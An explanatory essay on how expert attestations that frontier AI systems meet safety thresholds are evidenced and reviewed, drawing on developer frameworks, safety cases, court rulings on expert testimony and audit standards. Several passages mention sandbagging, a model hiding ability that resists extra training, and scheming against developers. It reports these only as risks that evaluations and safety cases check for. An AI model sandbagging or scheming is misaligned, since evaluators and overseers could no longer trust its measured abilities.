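# Expert attestations that a frontier AI system meets a safety threshold: how they are evidenced and tested

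## What an expert attestation of AI safety is

An expert attestation of AI safety is a statement by a named, accountable person or body that an AI system meets a stated safety standard. The companies that build the most capable systems make such statements when they decide whether to train a model further, use it internally or release it to customers. The statement may come with a long account of tests and reasoning, or be a single sentence of professional opinion.

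*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier AI systems as highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. The worry is that such systems could help people make biological or chemical weapons, automate cyberattacks, or act in ways that their developers cannot control. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

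That document is a safety framework, a developer's policy for assessing and reducing the risks of its frontier systems. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first framework in September 2023, and by late 2024 sixteen companies had promised to publish one. A framework covers all of a company's frontier systems, and an attestation applies it to a particular system or a group of similar ones.

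### Two kinds of threshold

A safety threshold is the stated level of capability, safeguard strength or risk against which someone judges a system. Frameworks mix two kinds.

A capability threshold is the point at which a system becomes dangerous enough to need safeguards. OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For example, a model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

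The second kind is a standard that the safeguards, or the risk that remains with them in place, must meet. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists capability thresholds and, for each, the "strong argument" for safety that a developer should be able to make. Neither company gives a number in these passages. Buhl and Sett's group sketch a numerical standard, without recommending it, under which the risk is unacceptable if the system has a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event that kills at least a thousand people.

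"Meets the threshold" can mean two nearly opposite things. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* warned that Astra, a then unreleased model, "may meet" the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. When Buhl, Hilton and colleagues write in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* about checking whether a system "meets the safety thresholds" in a developer's framework, they mean that the system passes. A model can do both if it is capable enough to need strong safeguards and has them. It is clearer to say that a system *crosses* a capability threshold and *satisfies* a safeguard or risk standard.

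The two claims also call for different evidence. A developer argues that a model has not crossed a capability threshold by showing that it failed at dangerous tasks even when people tried hard to make it succeed. To argue that safeguards meet a standard, the developer shows that people tried hard to defeat them and could not. A model that stays below a capability threshold is safe only if the developer set the threshold in the right place, and someone has to defend that claim too.

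Safety thresholds can also change between versions of a policy. In the April 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons was whether a model could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. By July, it was whether a model could replace the scarce world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit, and the damage considered was comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model might meet one threshold but not the other. Anthropic's commitment to its standards has changed too. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), notes that the company at first committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. Since February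 2026, it has presented its most demanding standards as recommendations for the whole industry, and it declines to promise that it will follow them alone. If an attestation names a threshold without its version and date, readers can't tell which definition was used or how firmly the company was committed to it.

### Attestations and neighbouring kinds of statement

The term "attestation" comes from conformity assessment, which checks products and organisations against requirements. Electropedia's *attestation* (2013), the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary entry, defines it as the "issue of a statement, based on a decision following review", that someone has demonstrated "fulfilment of specified requirements". This definition is adapted from the 2004 standard ISO/IEC 17000. The definition in the standard's 2020 edition, which Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces, omits "following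 review". Both definitions carry a note that the statement gives no contractual or legal guarantee by itself.

This definition fits frontier AI badly because developers seldom specify their requirements precisely enough for anyone to demonstrate that a system meets them. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It is more useful here to define an attestation loosely, as a statement that a named person or body presents as true and takes responsibility for.

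A test result is less than an attestation because it only records what a system did under set conditions, for example that it completed 12 of 40 programming tasks. Somebody still has to argue from that result to a conclusion about the threshold, and an attestation identifies who made that argument. A forecast differs from an attestation because it gives a probability for an event that will later happen or fail to happen, so it can be checked against the outcome. Most safety attestations are hard to check this way, because one would expect a year without a catastrophe if the safeguards were strong, but also if they were weak and nobody capable attacked them.

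The International Accreditation Forum's *What is certification* (2021) follows the ISO standard in calling certification a "third-party attestation". The standard calls a company's attestation about its own product a declaration. In these terms, a developer that vouches for its own model has made a declaration, however many experts it employs. Outside review of AI risk assessments is still some way from certification. Anthropic, which plans to submit its own assessments to such review, calls the practice an experiment for which "no well-established organizations or procedures" exist.

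An auditor gives an opinion on whether someone else's statement or conduct meets agreed criteria. The nearest thing in Anthropic's policy is a roughly yearly third-party review of whether the company followed its main procedures. The review does not assess the substance of the company's decisions, so Anthropic could pass it in a year when its experts badly misjudged a model.

### Judgement and fact

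Attestations about AI come in two forms that fail in different ways. An attestation of judgement is an expert's stated opinion that a system meets a safety threshold. An attestation of fact is a developer's formal statement about something it knows and a reviewer cannot fully check, such as how it trained a model, which data it left out, or whether customers will face the same safeguards as the testers did.

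An honest expert can be wrong about a judgement, and reviewers can correct the error by examining the evidence and the reasoning. If an attestation of fact is false, somebody lied, kept poor records or failed to ask a colleague, and reviewers need logs, documents and witnesses to correct it. Developers have reasons to limit reviewers' access to such facts. Anthropic, for example, expects to redact details of its training methods from the public versions of its risk assessments.

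Many important claims combine fact and judgement. For example, once AI systems can automate the work of large research teams, Anthropic would have a developer argue that its models "have not been deliberately or inadvertently trained with dangerous goals". The company can investigate whether its staff did this deliberately and attest to what it finds, because that is a fact about their conduct. Ruling out inadvertent training requires a judgement about the model's inner workings, which nobody can yet read with confidence. A single signature covering both claims would hide how much weaker the support is for the one about inadvertent training.

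### The safety case

The main tool for supporting a judgement of safety is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. It began in the British nuclear industry. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its formal introduction to 1965, the year of the Nuclear Installations Act, while *Building Confidence in Scientific Computing Software Via Assurance Cases* (2019) traces the idea to the Windscale reactor accident of the late 1950s. According to guidance from ONR, the British nuclear regulator, licences under the Act require operators to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. Other industries mostly adopted safety cases after disasters. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) describes how British rules for major chemical sites came in 1984, after the explosion at the Flixborough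 chemical plant in 1974 and the Seveso accident in Italy in 1976. Offshore oil followed after the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 men. Railways, defence and aviation adopted safety cases as well. AI followed in 2024, when the British government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), began a research programme on them. AISI noted that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already written versions of the idea into their frameworks, and warned that nobody could yet build a full case for systems much more advanced than those of the day. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older tradition, argue that AI researchers have departed from much of its method. They say the AI versions mostly justify a finished model at release, whereas safety engineers build the argument from the start of design.

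Writing a safety case and vouching for it are separate acts, and an organisation can do both without anyone having thought hard about the danger. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, reports in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the manufacturers wrote the aircraft's safety case. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base took no part, and very few of them knew it existed. The safety case was signed off during a PowerPoint session, although 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been properly dealt with.

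### Who attests, and when

The people at a developer who form the judgement are usually not the people who act on it. Under the April 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, the company's own subject experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, a periodic account of the dangers its models pose. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Both bodies must explicitly approve the decision if it relies heavily on the argument that other developers' systems pose much of the risk anyway.

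OpenAI divides the work similarly. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes expert recommendations on safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. When either company writes "we believe", readers may struggle to tell whether this is the view of the specialists or of the executives who accepted or rejected their advice.

Outsiders also take part. Anthropic's policy provides for external reviewers who read a lightly redacted Risk Report and publish their disagreements. Since late April, the Trust has had the power to approve the choice of reviewers, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI promised in August 2026 to have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test Astra's capabilities. Government institutes such as AISI also run their own evaluations. But an institute that reports how often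 a model completed a simulated attack has supplied a test result. It attests to safety only if it also states that the model meets a safety threshold and takes responsibility for that statement.

The statements attach to three decisions:

- **Further training.** Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model that reaches a Critical threshold obliges the company to halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.
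- **Internal use.** A model can do harm before any customer touches it, by sabotaging the research it assists or by helping a malicious employee. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend, before large-scale internal use of a model that reaches High in cybersecurity. Anthropic undertakes to publish a discussion within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significant new risks, so the public may read the assessment after the work has begun.
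- **Release.** This is the most familiar case, and the one that most writing on AI safety cases takes as its example.

### "Model M cannot do the work of an entry-level AI researcher"

Suppose a developer publishes this sentence: "In our expert judgement, Model M cannot do the work of an entry-level AI researcher." Anthropic has made a similar claim about a real model. From March 2025 it treated the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research as a capability threshold, reasoning that AI that does AI research could speed up every other danger. In February 2026 it determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Anthropic has since moved the threshold to models that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or that dramatically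 accelerate AI progress.

The Model M sentence is an attestation of judgement about a capability threshold. As written, it is also a generalised assertion, meaning that the reader cannot tell which evidence supports which part of it. "Our" might refer to the engineers who ran the tests, a committee that read a summary, or an executive. All of them may work for a company that would have to give the public a much longer argument if the model crossed the threshold. At Anthropic, for example, if a model had crossed the old threshold, the company would have had to set out the main risks of misalignment and how it had reduced them.

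The wording leaves as much open. "Cannot" might mean that the model fails at every research task, that it fails often enough to need supervision, or that it succeeds at a price no employer would pay. Anthropic's newer threshold at least defines competitive cost as within a factor of five. "The work" might mean all of a junior researcher's duties or only the part that is easy to test. The model's performance also depends on the tools it has, the computing time it may use, and whether the testers trained it further for the task. A model might also underperform on purpose in a test it recognises (sandbagging), and the reader does not know whether anyone checked for this.

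The sentence also doesn't give a degree of confidence. Experts could sign it whether they put their chance of being wrong at one in a hundred or one in three. It has no expiry date either, although better tools can make the same model more capable months after the tests. The sketch by Buhl and Sett's group allows for this with a buffer that assumes a year of improvement in tools and prompting, and it requires a new safety case once the buffer is used up.

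Even if the claim is true, it does not show that Model M is safe, because it covers only one ability. A model that could not do a junior research job might still help someone build a weapon or break into a power company, and the claim does not describe the safeguards that would prevent this.

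## Whether a general assurance is enough

People disagree about how much of their work the experts who sign the Model M sentence must show before anyone else relies on their conclusion. The experts may well be right, and they may have run hundreds of tests and argued over the results for a week before settling on the wording. Some people accept a general assurance from experts who know the system well, while others want each piece of evidence listed with the part of the claim it supports.

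### Three grades of the same claim

An attestation can be a bare assertion, an assertion with general reasons, or a particularised statement. The Model M sentence is a bare assertion:

> In our expert judgement, Model M cannot do the work of an entry-level AI researcher.

With general reasons, it might become:

> Our research and safety teams tested Model M extensively on AI research tasks and spoke to staff who use it every day. It makes errors of judgement that a junior researcher would not, and needs frequent correction. We therefore judge that it cannot do the work of an entry-level AI researcher.

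A particularised statement is much longer. With invented figures, it might read:

> We judge that Model M, release 2.1, cannot do the work of an entry-level AI researcher when our own staff use it with our standard coding tools and up to $500 of computing time per task. We define that work as 60 tasks drawn at random from those we gave first-year researchers last year. To pass, a model needs at least 30 of its 60 results accepted by graders who do not know who produced them. The graders accepted 11 of Model M's results and 47 of those from first-year researchers. To see whether we had got the best out of the model, a separate team spent four weeks improving the prompts and tools, which raised the score to 16. We also trained the model further on examples of good work, which should bring out an ability that a model is hiding, and the score did not jump. We have two doubts. No task took a person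 longer than two weeks, and our check for hidden ability could miss a model that resists the extra training. We put the chance that someone will get release 2.1 to a score of 30 while this statement is in force at about one in twenty. The statement expires on 1 September, and we will withdraw it sooner if anyone gets release 2.1 to 24, or if we change the tools or the spending limit. The head of capability testing and the two researchers who ran the tests have signed this statement.

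The specific statement claims much less than the general assurance. It does not cover release 2.2 or customers who connect the model to other tools, and readers who care about those cases can see that they need a different statement. They can also see which details to dispute. They might object that 30 out of 60 is too lenient, or that a year's worth of one company's tasks represents the job poorly.

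Few people would defend the bare assertion as a general policy. The harder question is whether general reasons are enough, and for which decisions.

### The case for particulars

The argument for giving particulars rather than a general assurance assumes that, with particulars, readers can locate errors, other people can check the work, the signers can update the statement when the model changes, and others can hold the signers to it.

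An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case is good evidence for the premise about locating errors. The safety case argued that DeepMind's model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind claimed that this would require situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) and the stealth of the most skilled humans, and that Gemini fell short. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) presents the work of six reviewers who spent about four person-months on the argument. DeepMind had stated the claim about stealth separately, so the reviewers could challenge it directly. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more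 than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Both accidents happened without stealth and required only access to an important system and a failure of the ordinary checks. If DeepMind had published only its experts' opinion that Gemini was too weak to scheme dangerously, the reviewers would have had no claim about stealth to test.

But breaking a claim into parts can also hide risks that no single part covers. The reviewers noted that DeepMind's framework treats misuse, AI research and misalignment as separate categories of risk. A criminal using a model that also has aims of its own doesn't fit neatly into any of them. An expert thinking about the system as a whole might notice this combination sooner than someone working down a list. Specific claims therefore help readers find mistakes in what the signers considered more than they help them find things the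 signers never thought of.

Different people can check different parts of the Model M statement. A second set of graders can mark the 60 results again, and an engineer can judge whether four weeks of improvement was a serious effort. This work stalls when a developer leaves out details, and reviewers who have to supply definitions end up assessing a claim that is partly their own. DeepMind's reviewers found no definition of "severe harm" in the safety case, so they defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also could not tell whether the "model" included its tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees.

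Outsiders still can't repeat a test described in detail, however, if the company keeps the 60 tasks and the model to itself. They learn only exactly what they were unable to check, which is still more than they would learn from a general assurance.

The case for updating is especially strong in AI. If the company gives Model M better tools, it has to repeat the tests, but it can keep the task list, the grading rules and the human researchers' scores. If it made only a bare assertion, staff must either start again or assume that the old conclusion still holds, which is much less work. Developers also try to change the properties that their attestations depend on. DeepMind's reviewers pointed out that situational awareness makes a model more useful, so the company is trying to increase an ability whose absence is supposed to keep the model safe. They wanted the safety case to explain what observed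 behaviour would invalidate it.

The remaining premise is that details bind the signer. If somebody shows in June that release 2.1 can complete 40 of the 60 tasks, the signers of the detailed statement must withdraw it, whereas the signers of the bare assertion can reply that they meant unsupervised work, or work at a price an employer would pay. Yet people who expect to be held to the details have a reason to choose ones they are sure to satisfy, such as an easy threshold or a short period of validity. Requiring them to defend the step from the details to the conclusion guards against this. Here, they would have to explain why 60 tasks from one company can represent a junior researcher's job, and that step may be the weakest part of the statement.

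These premises don't imply that a detailed statement is more likely to be true when the experts sign it. An experienced researcher's hunch could be more accurate than a statement based on a badly chosen list of tasks. Details make mistakes easier to find and correct, so their value depends on whether someone competent reads them before the decision.

### The case for general judgement

Experts know some things they cannot write down. Researchers who work with a model every day may notice that it sticks with a failing idea for too long, well before anyone has a test for this. American courts have the same difficulty with witnesses who rely on experience, and their standard example is a perfume tester who can distinguish 140 odours at a sniff. Under the committee notes to Federal Rule of Evidence 702, printed in the US Code's *Rules of Evidence* (2023), experience alone can be enough to support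 an opinion, but the witness must explain how the experience leads to the conclusion, why it is enough, and how they applied it to the facts.

An AI researcher could meet a similar requirement by stating how long they worked with Model M, on which projects, what went wrong, and how their predictions about earlier models turned out. Readers could then judge how far to trust the researcher's intuition, even though the researcher had not put it into words. This check is still weaker than the perfume tester's, because anyone can give the tester unlabelled bottles and count the mistakes, while the only full test of the claim about Model M is to try replacing a junior researcher with it.

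A second argument for general judgement is that the science is immature. There are few good tests of the abilities that matter most, and asking experts for specifics may push them towards whatever is easy to measure. Without its subjective assessments, Anthropic's answer about Claude Opus 4.6 might have looked more objective, but it would have been worse.

The committee behind Rule 702 drew the opposite lesson for courts, that the more subjective and controversial an expert's inquiry is, the more likely it is that the judge should exclude the testimony. A court can do this because one side has the burden of proof and loses if its evidence fails. In AI, the consequence of weak evidence depends on who carries the burden. If a developer must show that a model is safe before releasing it, it may not release the model while the science is too immature to show this, however confident its experts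 sound. If the developer may release the model unless somebody shows that it is dangerous, its own experts' unease may be the only check on release, and it would be reckless to ignore them until they could itemise their reasons. So it makes sense to accept a general judgement more readily from an expert who wants to stop than from one who wants to go ahead, at least where a mistaken delay would do much less harm than a mistaken release.

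Experts can also describe immaturity in detail. The Model M statement expresses its two doubts in two clauses, and readers learn more from them than from the word "extensively" in the version with general reasons.

A more practical objection is that some details need to stay secret. A detailed account of the mistakes a model makes in the steps for making a biological weapon would help anyone who wanted to correct them. Details of training methods have commercial value. If test tasks are published, developers can train on them, and the scores then mean little.

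The usual answer to the need for secrecy is controlled disclosure, in which the developer gives the full statement to a few trusted reviewers and publishes a version with the same structure but without the sensitive items. For each removed item, the public version can still name the claim it supports, the kind of evidence it is, and the reviewer who has read it. That reviewer can state whether the evidence is adequate. Developers and reviewers will disagree about what to redact, but the sensitive items should still be written down, because secrecy only justifies withholding particular items from particular readers.

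Controlled disclosure still leaves the public relying on someone's word, because a reviewer who reports that a redacted test was adequate is also giving a general assurance. That assurance deserves more trust than the developer's only if the reviewer is competent, saw the relevant evidence and had nothing to gain from a favorable report.

The last objection is that detail can mislead. A table of scores looks rigorous even when the tests measure the wrong thing, and a long document can replace thought, as it did with the Nimrod. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision. They also discuss the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argues that safety cases worsen people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a safety case built up throughout development, as they recommend, is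 itself a way of collecting evidence about risks.

This reply is only partly convincing. It describes how a good organisation would use a safety case, but Greenblatt worries about what people do when they have to produce one. A team that must argue for safety will look harder for evidence that supports its case than for evidence against it, no matter when it starts writing. The Model M statement partly guards against this by listing doubts and conditions for withdrawal, but the same team chose them.

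False precision is easier to avoid, because a statement can be specific without formal calculations. For example, "No task took a person longer than two weeks" is specific, but readers are unlikely to mistake it for an exact measure of risk. Two of DeepMind's reviewers tried to weigh the safety case's evidence formally by asking how much more likely each result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They found that this forced them to examine the evidence from different angles, but that the outputs were of no direct use.

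The closer a system is to the threshold, the more detail an attestation needs. If a model fails at almost everything a junior researcher does, a paragraph of general reasons may be enough, because no reasonable choice of tasks or tools would change the conclusion. Near the threshold, those choices can change it, so readers need to know what was tested and with which tools, which a general assurance leaves out.

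### Expert opinion in court

Lawyers call a bare assertion *ipse dixit*, Latin for "he himself said it". Courts have had to decide when to consider such an assertion, or an expert's conclusion that doesn't seem to follow from the reasons given.

The second problem arose in *General Electric Co. v. Joiner*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1997. Robert Joiner was an electrician in Thomasville, Georgia, who often had to put his hands and arms into the fluid that cooled the city's transformers. In 1983 the city discovered that some of the fluid contained PCBs, chemicals that Congress had largely banned five years earlier. Joiner developed lung cancer and sued the manufacturers. He had smoked for about eight years, but his experts testified that PCBs had probably contributed to his cancer.

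The experts cited animal studies and four studies of human populations. In the animal studies, infant mice developed tumours after researchers injected massive doses of PCBs into their stomachs or abdominal cavities. Joiner was an adult with far less exposure and a different kind of cancer. One of the human studies found more lung cancer deaths than expected at an Italian factory, but no grounds for blaming the workers' exposure there. Another found an increase that was not statistically significant. A third didn't mention PCBs, and the people in the fourth had also eaten toxic rice oil.

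The trial judge excluded the testimony, and the Supreme Court upheld her decision. Judges need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's say-so, and they may find "too great an analytical gap" between the two. They can therefore exclude more than bare assertions. Joiner's experts could have cited every study and still failed, because they did not explain how results from injected infant mice applied to a grown man. Similarly, a developer could attach 40 test reports to the Model M claim without explaining why they support it.

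Justice Stevens, who dissented in part, gave what may be the best judicial defence of general judgement. Joiner's experts had weighed the studies together with other evidence, including their interviews with him and his medical records, and had never claimed that any one study was enough. The trial judge had instead rejected the studies one at a time. Stevens saw nothing unscientific in experienced professionals weighing all the evidence, as the US Environmental Protection Agency did when it assessed cancer risks and as the manufacturers' own experts did. He also noted that Joiner's experts had relied on studies by at least 13 researchers, but only one of those studies was in the court record.

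Stevens was right that weak pieces of evidence can together support a strong conclusion. This works when they have different weaknesses, so that no single mistake would explain them all. But ten tests of Model M add little to one if all ten used the same inadequate tools. An expert who relies on the evidence as a whole should therefore explain why the pieces reinforce each other, which gives others something specific to check.

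The court decided only that the trial judge had not abused her discretion by excluding the experts, so another judge might have admitted them without making a legal error.

Rule 702 now explicitly requires the side that calls an expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. Many judges had treated a weak factual basis as something for the jury to weigh, a mistake the 2023 amendment corrected. The amendment also emphasized that an opinion must stay within what the expert's evidence and method can support.

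Forensic science was one reason for the change. In Judicature's *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, the rule committee's reporter recalls that Eric Lander, who was co-leading a review of forensic testimony for the president's science advisers, asked the committee to issue standards that would stop experts from overstating their results. The committee eventually included a note with the amendment. Under the note, forensic experts should avoid claiming absolute certainty when their methods are subjective, and judges should, where possible, receive an estimate of how often the method is wrong.

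By this standard, the Model M attestation should not say "cannot", because the evidence supports only a claim about 60 tasks, with certain tools, up to a certain cost. But the committee did not expect perfection, and it told judges not to "nitpick" an expert's wording. An expert who has not read every study may still testify, and the other side can raise the omission in cross-examination. Demands for detail in AI attestations should be similarly proportionate, or developers will include so much that the important evidence is hard to find.

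The UK Supreme Court was blunter in *Kennedy v Cordia (Services) LLP* (2016), where it called an expert's unsupported assertion "worthless". The case concerned a home carer in Glasgow who slipped on an icy path on her way to a client and injured her wrist. Her expert, an engineer named Lenford Greasly, testified that her employer should have considered anti-slip attachments for her shoes. Besides having strong qualifications, he cited published research, including an American study in which elderly people who wore one brand of attachment had 90% fewer falls, and named other employers who already supplied such devices. According to CMS's *The role of the expert witness in litigation*, a law firm's account of the case, the first judge relied on his evidence, a Scottish appeal court ruled it inadmissible, and the Supreme Court restored the first judge's decision.

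Greasly's detailed evidence also helped the other side, because it let the employer's lawyer see that research on falls in general might not settle what happened in one fall. In cross-examination, the lawyer apparently got him to agree that he could not say whether the attachments would have made any difference on the night in question. When the carer's lawyer questioned him again, he was puzzled by that answer and said that the attachments would probably have reduced the risk.

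In *TUI UK Ltd v Griffiths* (2023), the UK Supreme Court considered what should happen when an expert gives thin reasons and nobody challenges them. Peter Griffiths fell seriously ill on an all-inclusive holiday in Turkey and sued the travel company. His expert, the microbiologist Hugh Pennington, listed the likely infections and their incubation periods, then concluded that food or drink from the hotel had probably caused the illness. He did not explain why he had ruled out a burger at Birmingham airport or a meal in a nearby town. The company called no expert of its own and chose not to cross-examine him. It waited until the end of the trial to criticise his report, and the trial judge agreed and dismissed the claim.

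The Supreme Court held that this was unfair, weighed the evidence itself and found for Griffiths. A party that wants the court to reject an expert's evidence must normally put its objections to the expert first. The exceptions include obvious mistakes, cases where the expert has already had a fair chance to respond, and bare assertions. Parklane Plowden's *Uncontroverted Part 35 compliant reports to be accepted unless bare assertions*, a note from a barristers' chambers, quotes an example of a bare assertion that a High Court judge gave at an earlier stage of the case. The example is a one-sentence report in which Pennington gives his opinion that the hotel's food or drink probably caused the illness. His actual report was better than that, and the Supreme Court distinguished weak reasoning from a lack of any reasoning.

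The ruling can be applied to all three versions of the Model M claim. A reviewer can set the bare assertion aside without further discussion. If the experts give general reasons, the reviewer should tell them what is missing and let them answer before rejecting their view. The reviewer can do this with little effort by sending the expert focused written questions that state the challenge clearly, as the UK Supreme Court suggested. DeepMind's reviewers had little such exchange with the company. It clarified what it meant by its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Some of the gaps they found may therefore concern things that DeepMind knew and could have explained if asked.

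However, the courtroom duty to challenge an expert does not apply directly to AI attestations. A court can fairly treat an unchallenged expert's evidence as largely unanswered because the other side received the report, had a right to ask questions and had money at stake. People outside an AI company may not know that an attestation exists, so the absence of objections from them does not show that they have none.

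Courts also use a different standard of proof. Griffiths only had to show that the hotel was more likely than not to blame, so he could win with an expert who had a 40% chance of being wrong. Nobody should accept that chance of error when releasing a system that might kill thousands of people. AI also has no close equivalent to the separation of roles at a trial. A judge who excludes an expert has no stake in the outcome, whereas the executives who decide whether the experts' reasons are good enough at a developer also stand to gain from the release.

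### Management's word in an audit

Auditors face a problem closer to the attestation of fact. They depend on a company's managers for information they can't fully check, and must decide how much to rely on a signed statement from those managers.

International Standard on Auditing 580, *Written Representations*, requires auditors of financial statements to obtain a signed letter of general assurance from managers near the end of the audit. In it, the managers must confirm that they have fulfilled their responsibility for the accounts, given the auditor all the relevant information and recorded every transaction. The standard treats the letter as necessary evidence, but even a reliable letter is never sufficient by itself for any matter it covers, so the auditor must still gather other evidence. If the managers refuse to sign, or if the auditor doubts their integrity so much that the letter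 is unreliable, the auditor must decline to give an opinion on the accounts.

A reviewer of Model M could ask the company for a similar letter confirming that the testers had used the same release that customers will get, that the company had disclosed every test result, including the highest scores, and that it had not trained the model on the 60 tasks. The letter would prove none of this, but whoever signed it would have to ask colleagues first. If the company had left out an awkward test result, a named person would have made a false statement rather than just stayed silent.

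Auditors also distinguish two levels of assurance under ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial accounts. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, for example that a company has stated its emissions correctly in all material respects. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk of being wrong, and states only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the figures are materially wrong.

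"We judge that Model M cannot do this work" sounds like reasonable assurance. If the experts tried a few tasks and the model failed them, they can give only limited assurance, such as "nothing we saw suggests that it can". The two are easy to confuse in a press release, and which one is justified depends on how hard the experts looked. ISAE 3000 requires the report to summarise the work behind the conclusion. In a limited engagement, the report must also warn readers that the practitioner did less work and that the assurance is substantially lower. Auditors expect a modest conclusion to need more explanation because readers can't tell what "nothing came to our attention" is worth until they know where the practitioner looked.

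The comparison with auditing has limits too. An assurance engagement needs suitable criteria for measuring its subject. Accountants have detailed rules for what counts as revenue or debt, but AI developers have no agreed rules for what counts as "the work of an entry-level researcher", so two honest assessors could reach opposite conclusions from the same tests. Auditors also examine transactions that are already complete, whereas a model's abilities can change after it is assessed.

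Auditors can rely on sampling because most accounting errors that matter are either large or frequent. A dangerous AI model may behave well in thousands of tests and fail on one rare request, so an assessor who finds no problems in a sample has learned less than an auditor would. When auditors decline to give an opinion on a listed company's accounts, its investors, lenders and regulators take notice, but there is no such established system for responding when an outside reviewer declines to endorse an AI model, and the developer may release it anyway.

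## How a safety case ties a judgement to evidence

The detailed Model M statement lists scores, conditions and doubts, but readers have to work out how these support the conclusion that the model "cannot do the work of an entry-level AI researcher". Joiner's experts left the same kind of gap between their studies and their conclusion. A safety case includes the missing steps and a reason for each, so that a reader who doubts the conclusion can find the step they disagree with.

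### What a safety case contains

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four components:

- **Objectives** define "safe enough", for example as a limit on the yearly chance of an event that kills a thousand people.
- **Arguments** break the objectives into smaller claims and explain why those claims are sufficient together.
- **Evidence** consists of the observable facts that support the smaller claims.
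- **Scope** sets the conditions under which the case holds, including the system's design and safeguards, who can use it, and which later changes require a new case.

Reviewers are supposed to assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. The safety case must also argue for an outcome, so a developer that fully followed its own safety framework must still explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable. For Model M, the developer has to justify setting the danger threshold at junior research work, and test scores cannot justify that choice.

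Buhl and colleagues take four families of argument from earlier work by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer and others. A developer can argue that a system is too weak to cause serious harm (inability), that outside measures would stop it from doing so (control), that it could cause harm but reliably behaves well (trustworthiness), or that other AI systems have verified its safety (deference). The Model M claim belongs in an inability argument. Inability arguments are the easiest to support, but they stop working once a model is capable enough to cause serious harm, and in 2024 there were no well-established methods for supporting the other three kinds.

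Expert judgement is one type of evidence in this scheme, alongside tests, mathematical models, proofs and records of company procedures. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer consults experts about which capabilities would be dangerous, then submits their names, the method of consultation and the results. A reviewer can then examine the experts' opinion like any other evidence. But experts also make judgements that nobody submits as evidence, and these are easier to see when the argument is laid out more precisely.

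### Claims, Arguments, Evidence

Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) is a notation for laying out a safety case as a tree. A claim is a statement that could be true or false, and the top claim is the one the safety case is meant to establish. Each branch below it ends in evidence. An argument in CAE is the step that connects evidence to a claim, or smaller claims to a larger one.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, illustrate three kinds of step with a hypothetical case about cyberattacks:

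- **Decomposition** splits a claim into parts. The authors want to show that the developer could detect a new type of attack and take its AI system offline within seven days. They split this into claims about monitoring incidents, revising the safety case and carrying out an emergency shutdown.
- **Substitution** replaces a claim with a similar one that is easier to check. To show that a new kind of AI-enabled attack would cause less than $1 billion of damage in seven days, the authors use the claim that no new kind of attack in the past has caused more than that in the week after its detection.
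- **Evidence incorporation** connects a claim directly to a record of something observed. A successful trial of the emergency shutdown supports the claim about how long a shutdown takes.

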